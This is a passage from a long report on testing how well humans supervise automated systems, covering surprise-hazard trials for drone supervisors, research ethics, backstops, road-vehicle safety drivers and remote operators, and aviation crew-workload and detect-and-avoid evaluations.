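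However, the hit rate can be unrealistic even when the false-alarm rate is unchanged. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known T to 250 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary displays, with no measurable rise in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites another experiment, in which bursts of frequent targets increased both detections and false alarms. When Becker and colleagues used two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the added displays, and eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the frequent one. A drone trial with many aircraft and few other faults could therefore make supervisors better at spotting aircraft specifically.

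The most informative correction is to vary the event rate deliberately. Suppose supervisors miss 8% of conflicts that come every two hours, 12% of those that come every eight hours, and 16% of those that come every 32 hours. Each fourfold drop in frequency adds four points. If that pattern continued to the real rate of one conflict every 417 hours, they would miss about 23% and fail the 80% claim, despite passing it at every rate tested. This projection is uncertain because nobody knows whether the pattern continues, and staging 50 events at the slowest rate would take 1,600 hours of duty. It is still much safer than assuming that the trial rate makes no difference. The team should also analyze each person's first staged event separately because it is the closest to a real surprise, although 20 supervisors provide only 20 of these.

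### Surprise and consent

Research ethics normally requires people to know what they are agreeing to, but a surprise test depends on withholding some of that information. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure Guidance* (2020) permits deception only if no honest method would work, and never about anything that would affect a person's willingness to take part. Texas Tech University also requires that the risk be no greater than minimal, which would rule out a staged hazard that could really injure someone.

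A workable compromise is for supervisors to consent in advance to staged hazards at unannounced times. They learn what kinds of event to expect, how long the trial will last and who will see their results, but not the dates or scripts. They will still be expecting a staged hazard, though spreading the trial over several months, with some weeks free of them, should weaken that expectation. Road experiments that use surprise events have the same problem, usually with only one session per person.

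Supervisors are also employees, who may worry about their jobs if they refuse to take part or do badly. They should be able to decline without their manager finding out, and the company should promise in writing not to use individual results to discipline them. The promise may need an exception for dangerous incompetence, and if so, the consent form has to state it.

Researchers normally explain a deception afterwards. Seattle University's *Incomplete Disclosure and Deception in Research* allows a delay if early participants might reveal details to later ones. But a supervisor who believes a drone has just hit an aeroplane should not have to wait weeks for the truth. The team can immediately explain that the event was staged, and withhold the scores and other scripts until the trial ends. The supervisor may also need a short break from supervising the real drones. *Relationships Between Pilots’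 Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that more severely startled pilots processed information more slowly.

The legal duties depend on who runs and pays for the trial. In the United States, HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) sets out the general rule for research that federal departments conduct or support, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Is research involving the use of human subjects allowed?* points to the department's own version. A company that pays for its own trial may fall outside both rules. It should still get an independent ethics review, because its managers have a commercial interest in the trial going ahead.

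### The backstop

Live flights are safer with both human and automatic safeguards. For a drone test, Vierhauser and colleagues typically use four to six people, including a backup pilot and a safety inspector who keeps the take-off area clear. People may recognise a danger that nobody planned for, but they can also get bored and miss it. Livermore and Leonard describe an automatic safeguard, a simple, trusted program that monitors the aircraft and switches to a recovery mode when something goes wrong. The program does not get bored, but it only catches problems that its designers have defined, and according to the handbook, the line between safe and unsafe is often blurry.

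The supervisor may try less hard when a backstop is present. In theory, two independent inspectors who each find 70% of faults would together find 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews evidence that people are often not independent. In an earlier study of a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation so much less when they had a partner that two people together checked no more than one person alone. In Cymek's own experiments, people inspected images for rare targets. Those who could see a previous inspector's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors, but there was no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden.

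This is indirect evidence about drone supervisors, but it suggests that they should not be able to see or communicate with the backstop. They should know that the trial has protection, but not see when it is about to act. Being observed could also make them try harder than usual. To check whether the backstop or being observed affects supervisors' behavior, the team can compare how quickly they answer routine messages before and during the trial.

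The backstop must also leave the supervisor enough time. If it acts 15 seconds into the 18 that the drone supervisor has, nobody can know whether the supervisor would have acted after 17. If it waits the full 18 and then takes five seconds to decide, the drone is still descending when the aeroplane gets too close. A trial on a real collision course therefore cannot have both a fair test and a safe backstop. With a virtual aeroplane, the backstop can wait as long as necessary and guard against real dangers, such as a command that sends the drone towards a building. If the backstop acts before the deadline, the main analysis should count the event as a failure, and a second analysis should leave it out.

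### Stopping rules and bystanders

The team needs written rules for when to end a single run, pause the whole trial or abandon it. A run should end if a real hazard appears, and the virtual aeroplane should disappear from the map at once so that the supervisor can deal with the real hazard. The trial can usually continue after a supervisor misses a staged hazard, because those misses are part of what it measures. If a backstop fails, the next miss could hurt someone, so the trial should pause until the team has found the cause. It should also pause if a vehicle behaves in a way the team can't explain. The team should abandon the trial if it causes serious harm, or if supervisors miss enough hazards to show that the regime is clearly unsafe.

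TRL's London plan required a pause whenever the minibus left its operating conditions. The safety driver, software engineer and steward on board could also stop a session under criteria set in advance. Livermore and Leonard give a stricter example rule for testing autonomy, under which one "dangerous" grade fails the whole test and ends the event immediately. Anyone involved in a drone trial should be able to stop it, but someone whose job does not depend on finishing the trial should decide whether to restart it.

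Bystanders have not agreed to take part in the trial, and they cannot withdraw if they do not know about it. A sensible limit is that staged events should add no significant risk to what the public would face from the service anyway. The team can fly drones where an unexpected descent would not endanger anyone, and avoid making a car brake hard in front of real traffic. TRL's route was less than a mile long, on privately owned roads with a 5 mph limit, and marshals watched for hazards and answered questions from the public. National permits may impose further conditions.

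A virtual hazard can have effects outside the control room. While the supervisor deals with it, five real drones get less attention, so somebody else has to watch them. The supervisor may also call the police or air traffic control about a crash that never happened. Those services need to be told about the trial beforehand and given a fixed phrase that means an emergency is real.

### Changes, analysis and missing runs

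The software, displays, alert settings, procedures and staffing should stay the same throughout the trial. Automatic updates to a map or aircraft-tracking service are easy to overlook. If the team has to fix a safety fault, it should record the change and report the results from before and after it separately. A trial with 180 events on the old version and 120 on the new one provides only 120 direct tests of the version going into service. The team can argue for including the other 180 if the change could not have affected the supervisor, but it should do so before looking at the scores.

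The company also needs to date its analysis plan and file a copy with an outside body, preferably the authority. Cymek registered the image-inspection study publicly in this way. For the drone trial, the plan would fix the 18-second limit, which commands count as suitable, the reasons for excluding an event and how to treat early backstop actions. If a team could choose among five independent measures after the trial, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, it would have a 23% chance of getting at least one false pass.

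The report has to include every scheduled event, even those the team abandoned. Vierhauser and colleagues found that records of successful and failed steps in drone field tests are often missing or insufficient. Suppose a company schedules 100 events, cancels 12 because of "display problems" and reports 76 successes out of the remaining 88, or 86%. If supervisors would have missed all 12, the true figure is 76%, and the regime fails. Display problems are also part of the regime, so an event should count as soon as the hazard begins, whatever happens next.

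Many of these failures leave traces that an outside reviewer can look for:

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| Supervisors expect hazards | They do worse on their first event than on later ones; needless interventions rise when the trial begins |
| Staged hazards look fake | Supervisors can sort staged from real recordings better than chance |
| Timing is predictable | Success depends on the time since the last event or the number already seen that shift |
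| Practice hides a difference | The gap between regimes depends on which one people worked under first |
| The company enters its best people | Participants do better than their colleagues on routine work or standard skill tests |
| The trial avoids difficult hours | Few events occur late in the shift or at night |
| Hazards are too easy | Almost everyone succeeds, even with a degraded display |
| The backstop or an observer changes behaviour | Supervisors answer routine messages faster or more slowly than before the trial |
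| The backstop acts too early | Many of its actions come before the supervisor's deadline |
| The system changes during the trial | Event logs show several versions, or results jump on the date of an update |
| Bad runs disappear | The schedule lists more events than the results; cancellations often follow slow responses |
| The team chooses its analysis afterwards | The measures or exclusions differ from those in the dated plan |

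## Trials with drivers, safety drivers and remote operators on the road

Evidence on how well people supervise automated road vehicles ranges from closed-track experiments with a single staged hazard to crash reports from commercial robotaxi fleets. The track experiments provide good evidence on a narrow question. The commercial evidence covers far more driving, but most of it comes from the companies whose supervision is being evaluated, and it rarely includes how often a supervisor needed to act.

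### One surprise per driver

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest test-track evidence. In its three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable assisted car. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed an object in the road that the automation did not handle. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the second and third experiments, which had 76 drivers.

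The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a rural test road near Gothenburg and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, a technique called the Wizard-of-Oz method. The experimenters told participants to watch the road throughout and intervene when needed, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants had classroom training on this, and the rest had written instructions. Anyone who looked away repeatedly or for long received a reminder.

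The object was a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The lead car then blocked their view until they were about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 27 metres, so drivers had about 1.7 seconds to start braking, or somewhat longer to start steering around the object.

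Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28%, hit the object (95% confidence interval about 19% to 39%). All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Most of the delay came after drivers had noticed something. In the third experiment, the typical driver visibly reacted about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object but began to steer only about 1.5 seconds before. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to respond waits until an obstacle looks larger before acting. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation. They gave those ratings after the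 event, so the crash may have influenced their answers.

The experiments also tested whether drivers do better if they have to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. That is good evidence that keeping hands on the wheel is not enough to prevent crashes, but the requirement could plausibly do anything from lowering the crash rate by 17 percentage points to raising it by 25. Its effect may also depend on the hazard. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers responded better to a car drifting silently out of its lane if the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look ahead.

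This design tests whether a well-briefed supervisor will act, without an alert, the first time a very reliable system fails to cope. Because each driver faces only one event, the results need no correction for clustering, but the team needs a new person for every event. If a drone company gave each of its 20 supervisors one such surprise and all of them succeeded, it could rule out only failure rates above 14%. The company could still use the test to look for severe overtrust before a larger trial. After a hidden pilot had flown the drones flawlessly for several hours, the company could stage a conflict with no alert, then ask supervisors what they had expected the drone to do.

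The Gothenburg team could let people crash because the obstacle was soft and another driver was on board. A drone trial can get the same protection by using a virtual aeroplane as the obstacle. The choice of response is harder to transfer to drones, because almost any firm braking or steering would have helped the drivers, whereas a drone supervisor may need to choose between climbing, descending and turning.

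These experiments are dated because they used a 2016 car and simulated automation, and the reanalysis had no group driving manually for comparison. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a newer study, made that comparison in a simulator. Participants made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when they were supervising the automation than when they were driving themselves, and they had less time left before a collision. This supports the idea that supervision itself slows the response, but the simulator leaves out the physical danger that might make a real driver act sooner.

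### Ordinary driving and attention monitoring

A naturalistic study records what people do on their own journeys, with no staged hazards. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, an older project by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lent each of 120 drivers one of ten instrumented cars for four weeks. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automatic steering and speed control both active. They sometimes did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether the automation was on. They generally supervised the car actively and responded to its requests to intervene.

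That is more reassuring than the track result, but the two are compatible. The Gothenburg drivers were also watching the road when they hit the object. The participants in the naturalistic study averaged only about 590 miles with both functions active, which may be too little for overtrust to develop. The researchers also could not arrange for each driver to meet a hazard that the automation missed. A drone company can easily use the same method by recording how supervisors divide their attention over several weeks of normal work. The method does not depend on the vehicle being able to stop, but it measures habits rather than success in an emergency.

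Driver monitoring systems use cameras or other sensors to detect inattention and prompt the driver to look back at the road. The track experiments suggest that these systems should assess long stretches of driving as well as the last few seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues of where drivers looked during the 30 minutes before the object appeared. Three patterns indicated a higher risk of crashing: seldom looking at the road ahead, keeping the gaze unusually fixed on its centre, and responding slowly to attention reminders. The first was the most common, seen in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

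The 70% figure, about 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed, is not enough to set an alarm without knowing how many of the other 55 drivers also seldom looked ahead. If five of them did, three quarters of the drivers who triggered the alarm would have crashed. If 40 did, only 27% would have crashed, about the same as for all 76 drivers. A control room that wants to use gaze as a warning sign should therefore set its threshold with one group of supervisors and test it on another. Even a well-set alarm may not prevent a crash, since more than a quarter of drivers in the track experiments crashed despite reminders.

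### Safety drivers and safety monitors

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver was watching television on a phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. NTSB investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The driver looked up about one second before impact.

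The investigators identified the driver's distraction as the immediate failure, but also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. The company had removed a safeguard by going from two people in each test car to one, without adequately checking whether the remaining driver could do the job alone. Managers could have reviewed recordings of drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

A trial of the new arrangement would have had a good chance of finding the problem. Suppose safety drivers look at a phone 10% of the time. An assessor riding along would probably miss this, because drivers put their phones away when somebody is watching. Thirty unannounced events at random times on ordinary shifts would have a 96% chance of catching at least one driver on the phone. Reviewing a random sample of video would be even cheaper and would put nobody at risk.

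A company needs video recordings to find drivers who look away from the road, as the Tempe driver did. It also needs staged hazards, because the Gothenburg drivers were watching the road and still did not act, which video would not have revealed. Banning phones would not be enough to keep drivers attentive. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes evidence that people's minds wander during monotonous supervision even without a distraction, and argues that anyone assigning blame for a crash should consider whether the driver could realistically have responded in time.

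Evidence on the safety monitors who ride in robotaxis comes mainly from crash reports. Tesla began removing monitors from some of its robotaxis in January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, Motorhead (2026) counted 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without one in Tesla's reports to NHTSA through September. The cars without monitors had covered nearly two million miles, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash.

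These figures are very weak evidence of how well the monitors performed. A crash report cannot show how many crashes a monitor prevented, and a crash can happen without the monitor failing. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) concluded that inattentive human drivers had caused most of Tesla's earlier crashes by running into its cars. The software, routes and cities also changed between the two periods.

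A safety driver who is unsure what is happening can usually brake, since a stationary car is normally safer than a moving one. This makes the job easier to learn and to score. A drone supervisor can order some aircraft to hover, but a hovering drone keeps using its battery and may still be in an aeroplane's path. Designers of drone trials can borrow the random video checks and unannounced events, but they should not assume that the cautious response is always safe.

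### Remote driving

Tesla's crash reports are also among the few public sources of evidence on remote driving in commercial service. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph after a monitor asked for help with navigation. In May, a third was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when the car struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Motorhead had counted five such crashes by September.

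Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was at the wheel in both Austin crashes. Having a second person in the car evidently did not guarantee that someone would stop it. The reports do not establish why, but each person may have assumed the other was in charge. A trial with two supervisors should therefore stage some errors by one of them and measure whether the other intervenes.

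Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is expected because companies file these reports only after a crash. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Five crashes would be a rate of 1% over 500 sessions, which would be alarming for such slow driving, but 0.01% over 50,000.

Tesla also writes the reports itself. It withheld the descriptions of its crashes until May 2026, and without them the Houston crash would have looked like an automated car hitting a tree. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, although it wrote in the descriptions that a person was driving remotely. In two of the five, it did not mark a remote operator in the driver-type field. The coded fields alone therefore don't reliably show who was driving, so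 the descriptions are needed as well.

In a controlled experiment, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (*Revisiting Direct Control*, 2026) had 18 people remotely drive a car-sized electric vehicle around an obstacle course in a car park. Drivers had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave around obstacles and stop at a line. Each person completed the course with each of three displays: camera pictures, a view from above built from LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), and a front camera combined with a LiDAR view from above. The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour any one of them.

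| Average result | Cameras | LiDAR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per lap | 149 seconds | 168 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43 | 48 | 35 |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 65 | 51 | 78 |

Participants clearly found the combined display the most usable. It also produced significantly faster laps and lower workload than LiDAR alone, but it was not significantly better than the cameras on either measure. The number of collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays, so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the combined display "maximizes safety margins". The experiment was also too small to show that the displays were equally safe. The combined display could plausibly cause almost one collision fewer per lap than the cameras, or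 one more.

Several features of the experiment probably made the task easier than commercial remote driving. Participants could practise on the course for as long as they liked, whereas a Tesla operator may connect to a stuck car on an unfamiliar street. The laps were short and slow, and the control station was in the same car park. The video transmitter added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, during which a car at 10 mph travels about 11 centimetres, but the researchers did not measure the total delay. But most participants were students with little or no experience of remote driving, so trained staff might have hit fewer obstacles.

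The researchers also removed about 7% of the performance data as outliers so that "extreme, unrepresentative maneuvers" would not distort the averages, but a safety trial should keep that data.

Despite these weaknesses, the study is a useful advance. Kuczma and colleagues list eight earlier projects with real vehicles, of which five give no number of participants and three had eight each. The study's design tests whether changing the display affects how well the same person controls a real vehicle. A drone team can use the same design by having each pilot fly a real aircraft with every display, in varied order, and can add realistic delays and unfamiliar starting points.

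The safety arrangements are harder to copy in drone trials. A remote driver who loses track of the obstacles can stop and look around, and hitting a cone does little damage. According to the companies' letters to Markey, Tesla's operators can begin direct control only from a standstill, after the system has checked the connection and the car's condition. A drone pilot may have to take over an aircraft that is already moving and being pushed by the wind, and some fixed-wing drones cannot stop in the air. A drone trial therefore has to time the whole handover, including how long the pilot takes to understand the situation.

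### Remote assistance

Remote assistants need a different kind of test because they answer questions instead of steering. Researchers have mostly studied their workplaces away from real traffic. One recent example, listed by Kuczma and colleagues, is Tener and Lanir's command-based interface, which lets a person guide an automated car without driving it. Fourteen people evaluated it in a simulation, without controlling a vehicle. This kind of study can reveal confusing buttons or missing information, but it can't measure how often a working assistant will misjudge a real scene.

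The companies running large fleets could measure this, but they have published very little. The table below combines the companies' letters with further answers they gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so all of its data is self-reported.

| Company | One-way message delay | Working time | Errors in which remote staff played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | 12-hour shifts | None listed |
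| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes | Withheld as confidential |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant; 80 ms back | Not given | No crashes or near misses |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Typically 7.5 hours of active work | Not given |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms in the US; 250 ms abroad | Typically 9-hour shifts | Withheld as confidential |
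| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not given | Refers to federal crash reports |

The delays are the most precise figures but probably the least important for assistance, because a tenth of a second of network delay makes little difference if the car is waiting safely. The assistants' error rate matters much more. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time, so it must have relevant data, but its letter includes neither score. Motional's statement that remote assistance has contributed to no crashes or near misses is hard to interpret without the number of requests and the company's definition of a near miss.

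Staffing figures do not measure the error rate or the workload either. In February 2026, about 70 Waymo assistants were on duty at any time, supporting 400,000 rides a week. Together they worked 11,760 hours a week, so there were about 34 rides for each hour an assistant worked. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, an assistant could handle at most 120 an hour, or about 3.5 per ride. The true number could be anywhere below that, so an assistant might be almost idle or constantly busy, and the two cases would need very different tests of alertness.

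Motional gives one of the few figures on what assistants do. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026, software improvements had reduced this to about 6%. Because these are shares, we can't tell from them whether the total number of requests fell. But the job can change quickly, and a trial that used the 2022 mix of events would mostly test a task that assistants now rarely perform. Drone companies should check their own request logs for a similar shift before they reuse an old set of test events.

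Outside audits can fill some of the gap. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at a Waymo assistance centre and confirmed that its training and practices followed the industry's guidelines. An audit like this can establish whether a company follows its own procedures and whether its assistants are advising rather than driving, but it does not measure how often assistants who follow the procedures give a wrong answer.

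The most revealing public error, in the Austin school-bus case, came to light partly because the bus carried cameras to record vehicles that passed its stop arms. The school district reported several incidents involving Waymo cars, and in December 2025 Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The assistant gave the wrong answer a month later, on a dry road in clear daylight, according to the NTSB. The scene was not especially difficult to see, which suggests that a trial should include ordinary questions as well as strange ones. Independent recording is also worth copying. In a drone trial, the authority could use its own aircraft-tracking receiver to look for conflicts that the company did not report.

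A company could measure its assistants' error rate by slipping recorded scenes with known answers into their normal queue, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images. This should be feasible, since Waymo already plays back real events in training. If 20 assistants each answered the same 40 questions, the company could tell whether errors came from particular assistants or from scenes that confuse almost everyone. Shi and colleagues point out that workplace software may modify the sensor data before it reaches the screen, so the recordings would have to run on the normal workstations.

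The team should also test how the vehicle responds to bad advice. On a closed site, an assistant could deliberately approve a blocked path or deny that a bus was displaying its stop signals. Waymo says it already checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths, but the Austin case suggests testing wrong answers about traffic rules too. If the car rejected 59 out of 59 wrong answers of one kind, the team could claim with 95% confidence that it rejects at least 95% of such answers under those conditions. Drone teams can run a similar test by having a supervisor order a simulated descent towards a building and checking whether the software refuses.

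Some ways of reducing errors work only if the vehicle can wait. Suppose each assistant answers 5% of questions wrongly. If three assistants answered independently and the car followed the majority, the error rate would fall to about 0.7%. The benefit would be smaller if a blurred picture misled all three, and the car would have to wait until at least two of them agreed. That delay is acceptable for a car that has stopped out of the traffic, but probably not for a drone with 18 seconds to avoid an aeroplane.

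## How crew workload and remote piloting are tested in larger aircraft

Aviation authorities were assessing crew workload long before anyone proposed fleets of drones. In 1981, a US presidential task force examined whether the new jets that manufacturers were preparing could be flown safely by two people instead of three. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), an advisory circular still listed as active, describes the evaluation method that came out of this work. The method relies mainly on expert judgement. NASA's later trials with remote pilots, by contrast, produced a response time that helped determine the radar range an aircraft needs.

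### Deciding how many pilots an airliner needs

Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires a crew large enough for safe operation, considering each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aeroplane will do. The Code's *Appendix D to Part 25* (2026) sets no maximum workload, but it lists six basic workload functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running and monitoring the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. It also lists factors that affect workload, such as how much monitoring the crew has to do and what happens if one pilot is incapacitated.

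The manufacturer usually decides the crew size when it designs the cockpit, so the evaluation tests its prediction that a crew of that size can handle the workload. The evaluation often starts with a time line analysis, which divides the time a pilot's tasks take by the time available. If a pilot has 60 seconds for tasks that take 45, the workload is 75%. The FAA does not say what percentage is too high, so the manufacturer compares the result with figures for aircraft already in service. The method works well for visible tasks such as moving controls and entering data, but it is a poor measure of how hard the pilot has to think.

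The team then uses analysis or a simulator to choose which failures to include in the flight tests. The flights should resemble airline work, with busy airports, bad weather, night departures, full working days and minimum rest periods. Many scenarios begin with a fault that airlines may legally leave unrepaired for a while, then add a simulated failure during the flight. Trials that introduce one fault into an otherwise fault-free system would miss this demanding combination.

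If the operating rules require two pilots, the tests must also show that one can land safely after the other is completely incapacitated at any point in the flight. The FAA cites accident data from the 1980s to explain its reluctance to approve single-pilot airliners. In private and other general flying, 262 incapacitations led to 180 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. In airline flying, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally in 51 cases. The contrast probably overstates the benefit of a second pilot, because accident data are likely to omit lone pilots who felt ill but landed safely. Even a perfect record in 51 cases rules out only failure rates above about 6%.

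The FAA strongly recommends that airline pilots who routinely fly similar aircraft join test pilots in judging workload. The pilots compare how easily they can do each task in the new cockpit and in one already proven in service, using the same or very similar scenarios. Observers record errors, missed messages and trouble with checklists. Because pilots and conditions vary, the FAA asks for coarse rankings of workload instead of precise scores. An aircraft with a higher workload than the proven one still passes if the certification team agrees that properly trained pilots can handle everything on the Appendix D list.

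This method works well for finding practical problems, such as a checklist that takes too long when the radio is busy. But it has no required number of crews or events and no maximum failure rate, so it could not show that a drone supervisor succeeds 80% of the time. It also requires a suitable aircraft for comparison. The FAA warns that the comparison may be less useful if the new design greatly changes the automation or the pilots' duties, as happens when a company moves from one drone per supervisor to ten.

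In 1993 the FAA noted that its rules for large aeroplanes had no requirements specifically about human factors, so problems with confusing equipment tended to come up in the crew-size evaluation. It filled that gap in 2013 with section 25.1302, which requires manufacturers to give trained crews the controls and information they need, in a clear form and in time to use them. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene where the task requires it. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that are reasonably likely in service, though this does not cover lapses in manual flying skill or deliberate misuse.

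The two rules cover different failures. Suppose a drone supervisor orders drone four to land while believing drone five is selected. The supervisor may have had plenty of spare capacity, so a workload test would not reveal the problem. A test modeled on section 25.1302 would check whether the display makes the mistake obvious and whether the supervisor can cancel the order before the drone gets too low.

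### One pilot at the controls while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, to assess whether this "extended minimum-crew" flying could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The researchers listed what crews do in normal flight and in emergencies, then considered how each task would change with one pilot resting. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey and two simulator trials.

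In the larger trial, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) had nine crews each fly two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot flew alone until deciding to call for help. Captains were usually back in their seats within about three minutes of the call, but they were not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, recovered and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely airport for a diversion. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems over the North Atlantic.

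Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs by using the aircraft's systems or taking part in decisions too early. They had spent the rest period wide awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they had less reason to hold back than someone who had just woken up. Even so, several pilots called the rule artificial and unworkable in real operations. This is probably the trial's most useful finding, since a safety case that depends on a captain holding back during an emergency looks weak if most captains will not do so in a simulator.

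The workload ratings were much harder to interpret. In the hydraulic scenario, the median rating for mental demand among the pilots flying alone was 7.9 out of 10, but two pilots gave it 10 and two gave it 0. The awareness ratings, from the SART questionnaire, were even more puzzling. Captains returning to the hydraulic emergency had a median score of 46.9, compared with 32.8 for the pilots who had been there throughout, although the captains had missed the first failure. They may have caught up quickly from the aircraft's status pages, as many said they had. But they also had less to do, which would tend to raise their scores because SART subtracts demand.

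The video recordings showed one pilot, flying alone, choosing to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. The pilot discovered the error while explaining the decision to the captain. In another crew, a captain who had already returned missed the same closure notice and also chose Lisbon at first. No crew flew either scenario with both pilots on duty from the start, so the trial cannot show how many of the mistakes came from flying alone. Rutten and colleagues present the trial as a search for hazards, not a measurement of risk, and nine crews were enough for that purpose.

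The smaller trial, in EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, had five crews and found no effect of sleep inertia on their performance. Five crews are far too few to cast doubt on earlier research, which suggests that the effects can last up to 35 minutes.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" with only one pilot at the controls. A second pilot catches mistakes, and the researchers found no technology that could replace all of this checking. A second pilot also notices when a colleague becomes ill, after an average of about 90 seconds in one simulation study. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially if the pilot is only partly incapacitated. A pilot alone at the controls for two and a half hours also cannot go to the toilet, and the only person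 available to take over may have just woken up.

The conclusion is about whether reduced crews were proven safe enough, as in a non-inferiority test. The study did not measure how much more dangerous they would be. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well they would work. A drone company that withholds similar details should expect the same conclusion, because an authority cannot count a safeguard in the company's favor without those details.

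Before the study ended, Airbus argued that new technology would help crews organise their time in the cockpit better, while European pilots called flying with one pilot in the cockpit "a gamble with safety", according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research after the result. The pilots' unions welcomed the report in a statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. They called it "a clear validation" of their concerns but "not a final verdict", and the second phrase is closer to what the study found.

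The unions also have an objection that simulator tests cannot settle. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argued in an earlier position paper that the plan was meant to stretch the limits on working hours. Pilots in the A350 trial raised a related worry that a first officer might hesitate to wake the captain. If a long flight is legal only because each pilot gets enough rest, interrupting the captain's rest could mean abandoning the trip.

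EASA now plans to develop the new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots on duty, and to consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. This order is sensible because the second pilot serves as a backup while data on the new equipment accumulate.

### Avoiding other aircraft from the ground

The pilot of a large remotely piloted aircraft cannot look out of the window for other traffic and has to rely on a detect-and-avoid display. *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations in Support of SC-228 Minimum Operational Performance* (Fern, 2017) describes four simulations that NASA ran to help RTCA, a US standards organisation, decide what such a display must include. Each pilot controlled one simulated aircraft, talked to air traffic control, and had to stay "well clear" of other traffic, which means keeping a wider buffer than is needed just to avoid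 a collision. In the later simulations, a pilot lost well clear roughly when another aircraft was 35 seconds from passing within 0.75 nautical miles horizontally and 450 feet vertically.

NASA used two main measures. Total response time ran from the alert to the pilot's final command to the aircraft. The loss rate was the share of predicted losses of well clear that happened.

| Simulation | What it compared | Typical response | Losses of well clear |
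|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic and advanced displays, on a separate screen or on the main map | 38 seconds | 44% |
| 2 | Traffic information alone, or with different tools for choosing a manoeuvre | 15 seconds | 13% |
| 3 | Traffic information alone, or with three kinds of guidance | 14 seconds for urgent warnings, 24 for earlier alerts | 4% |
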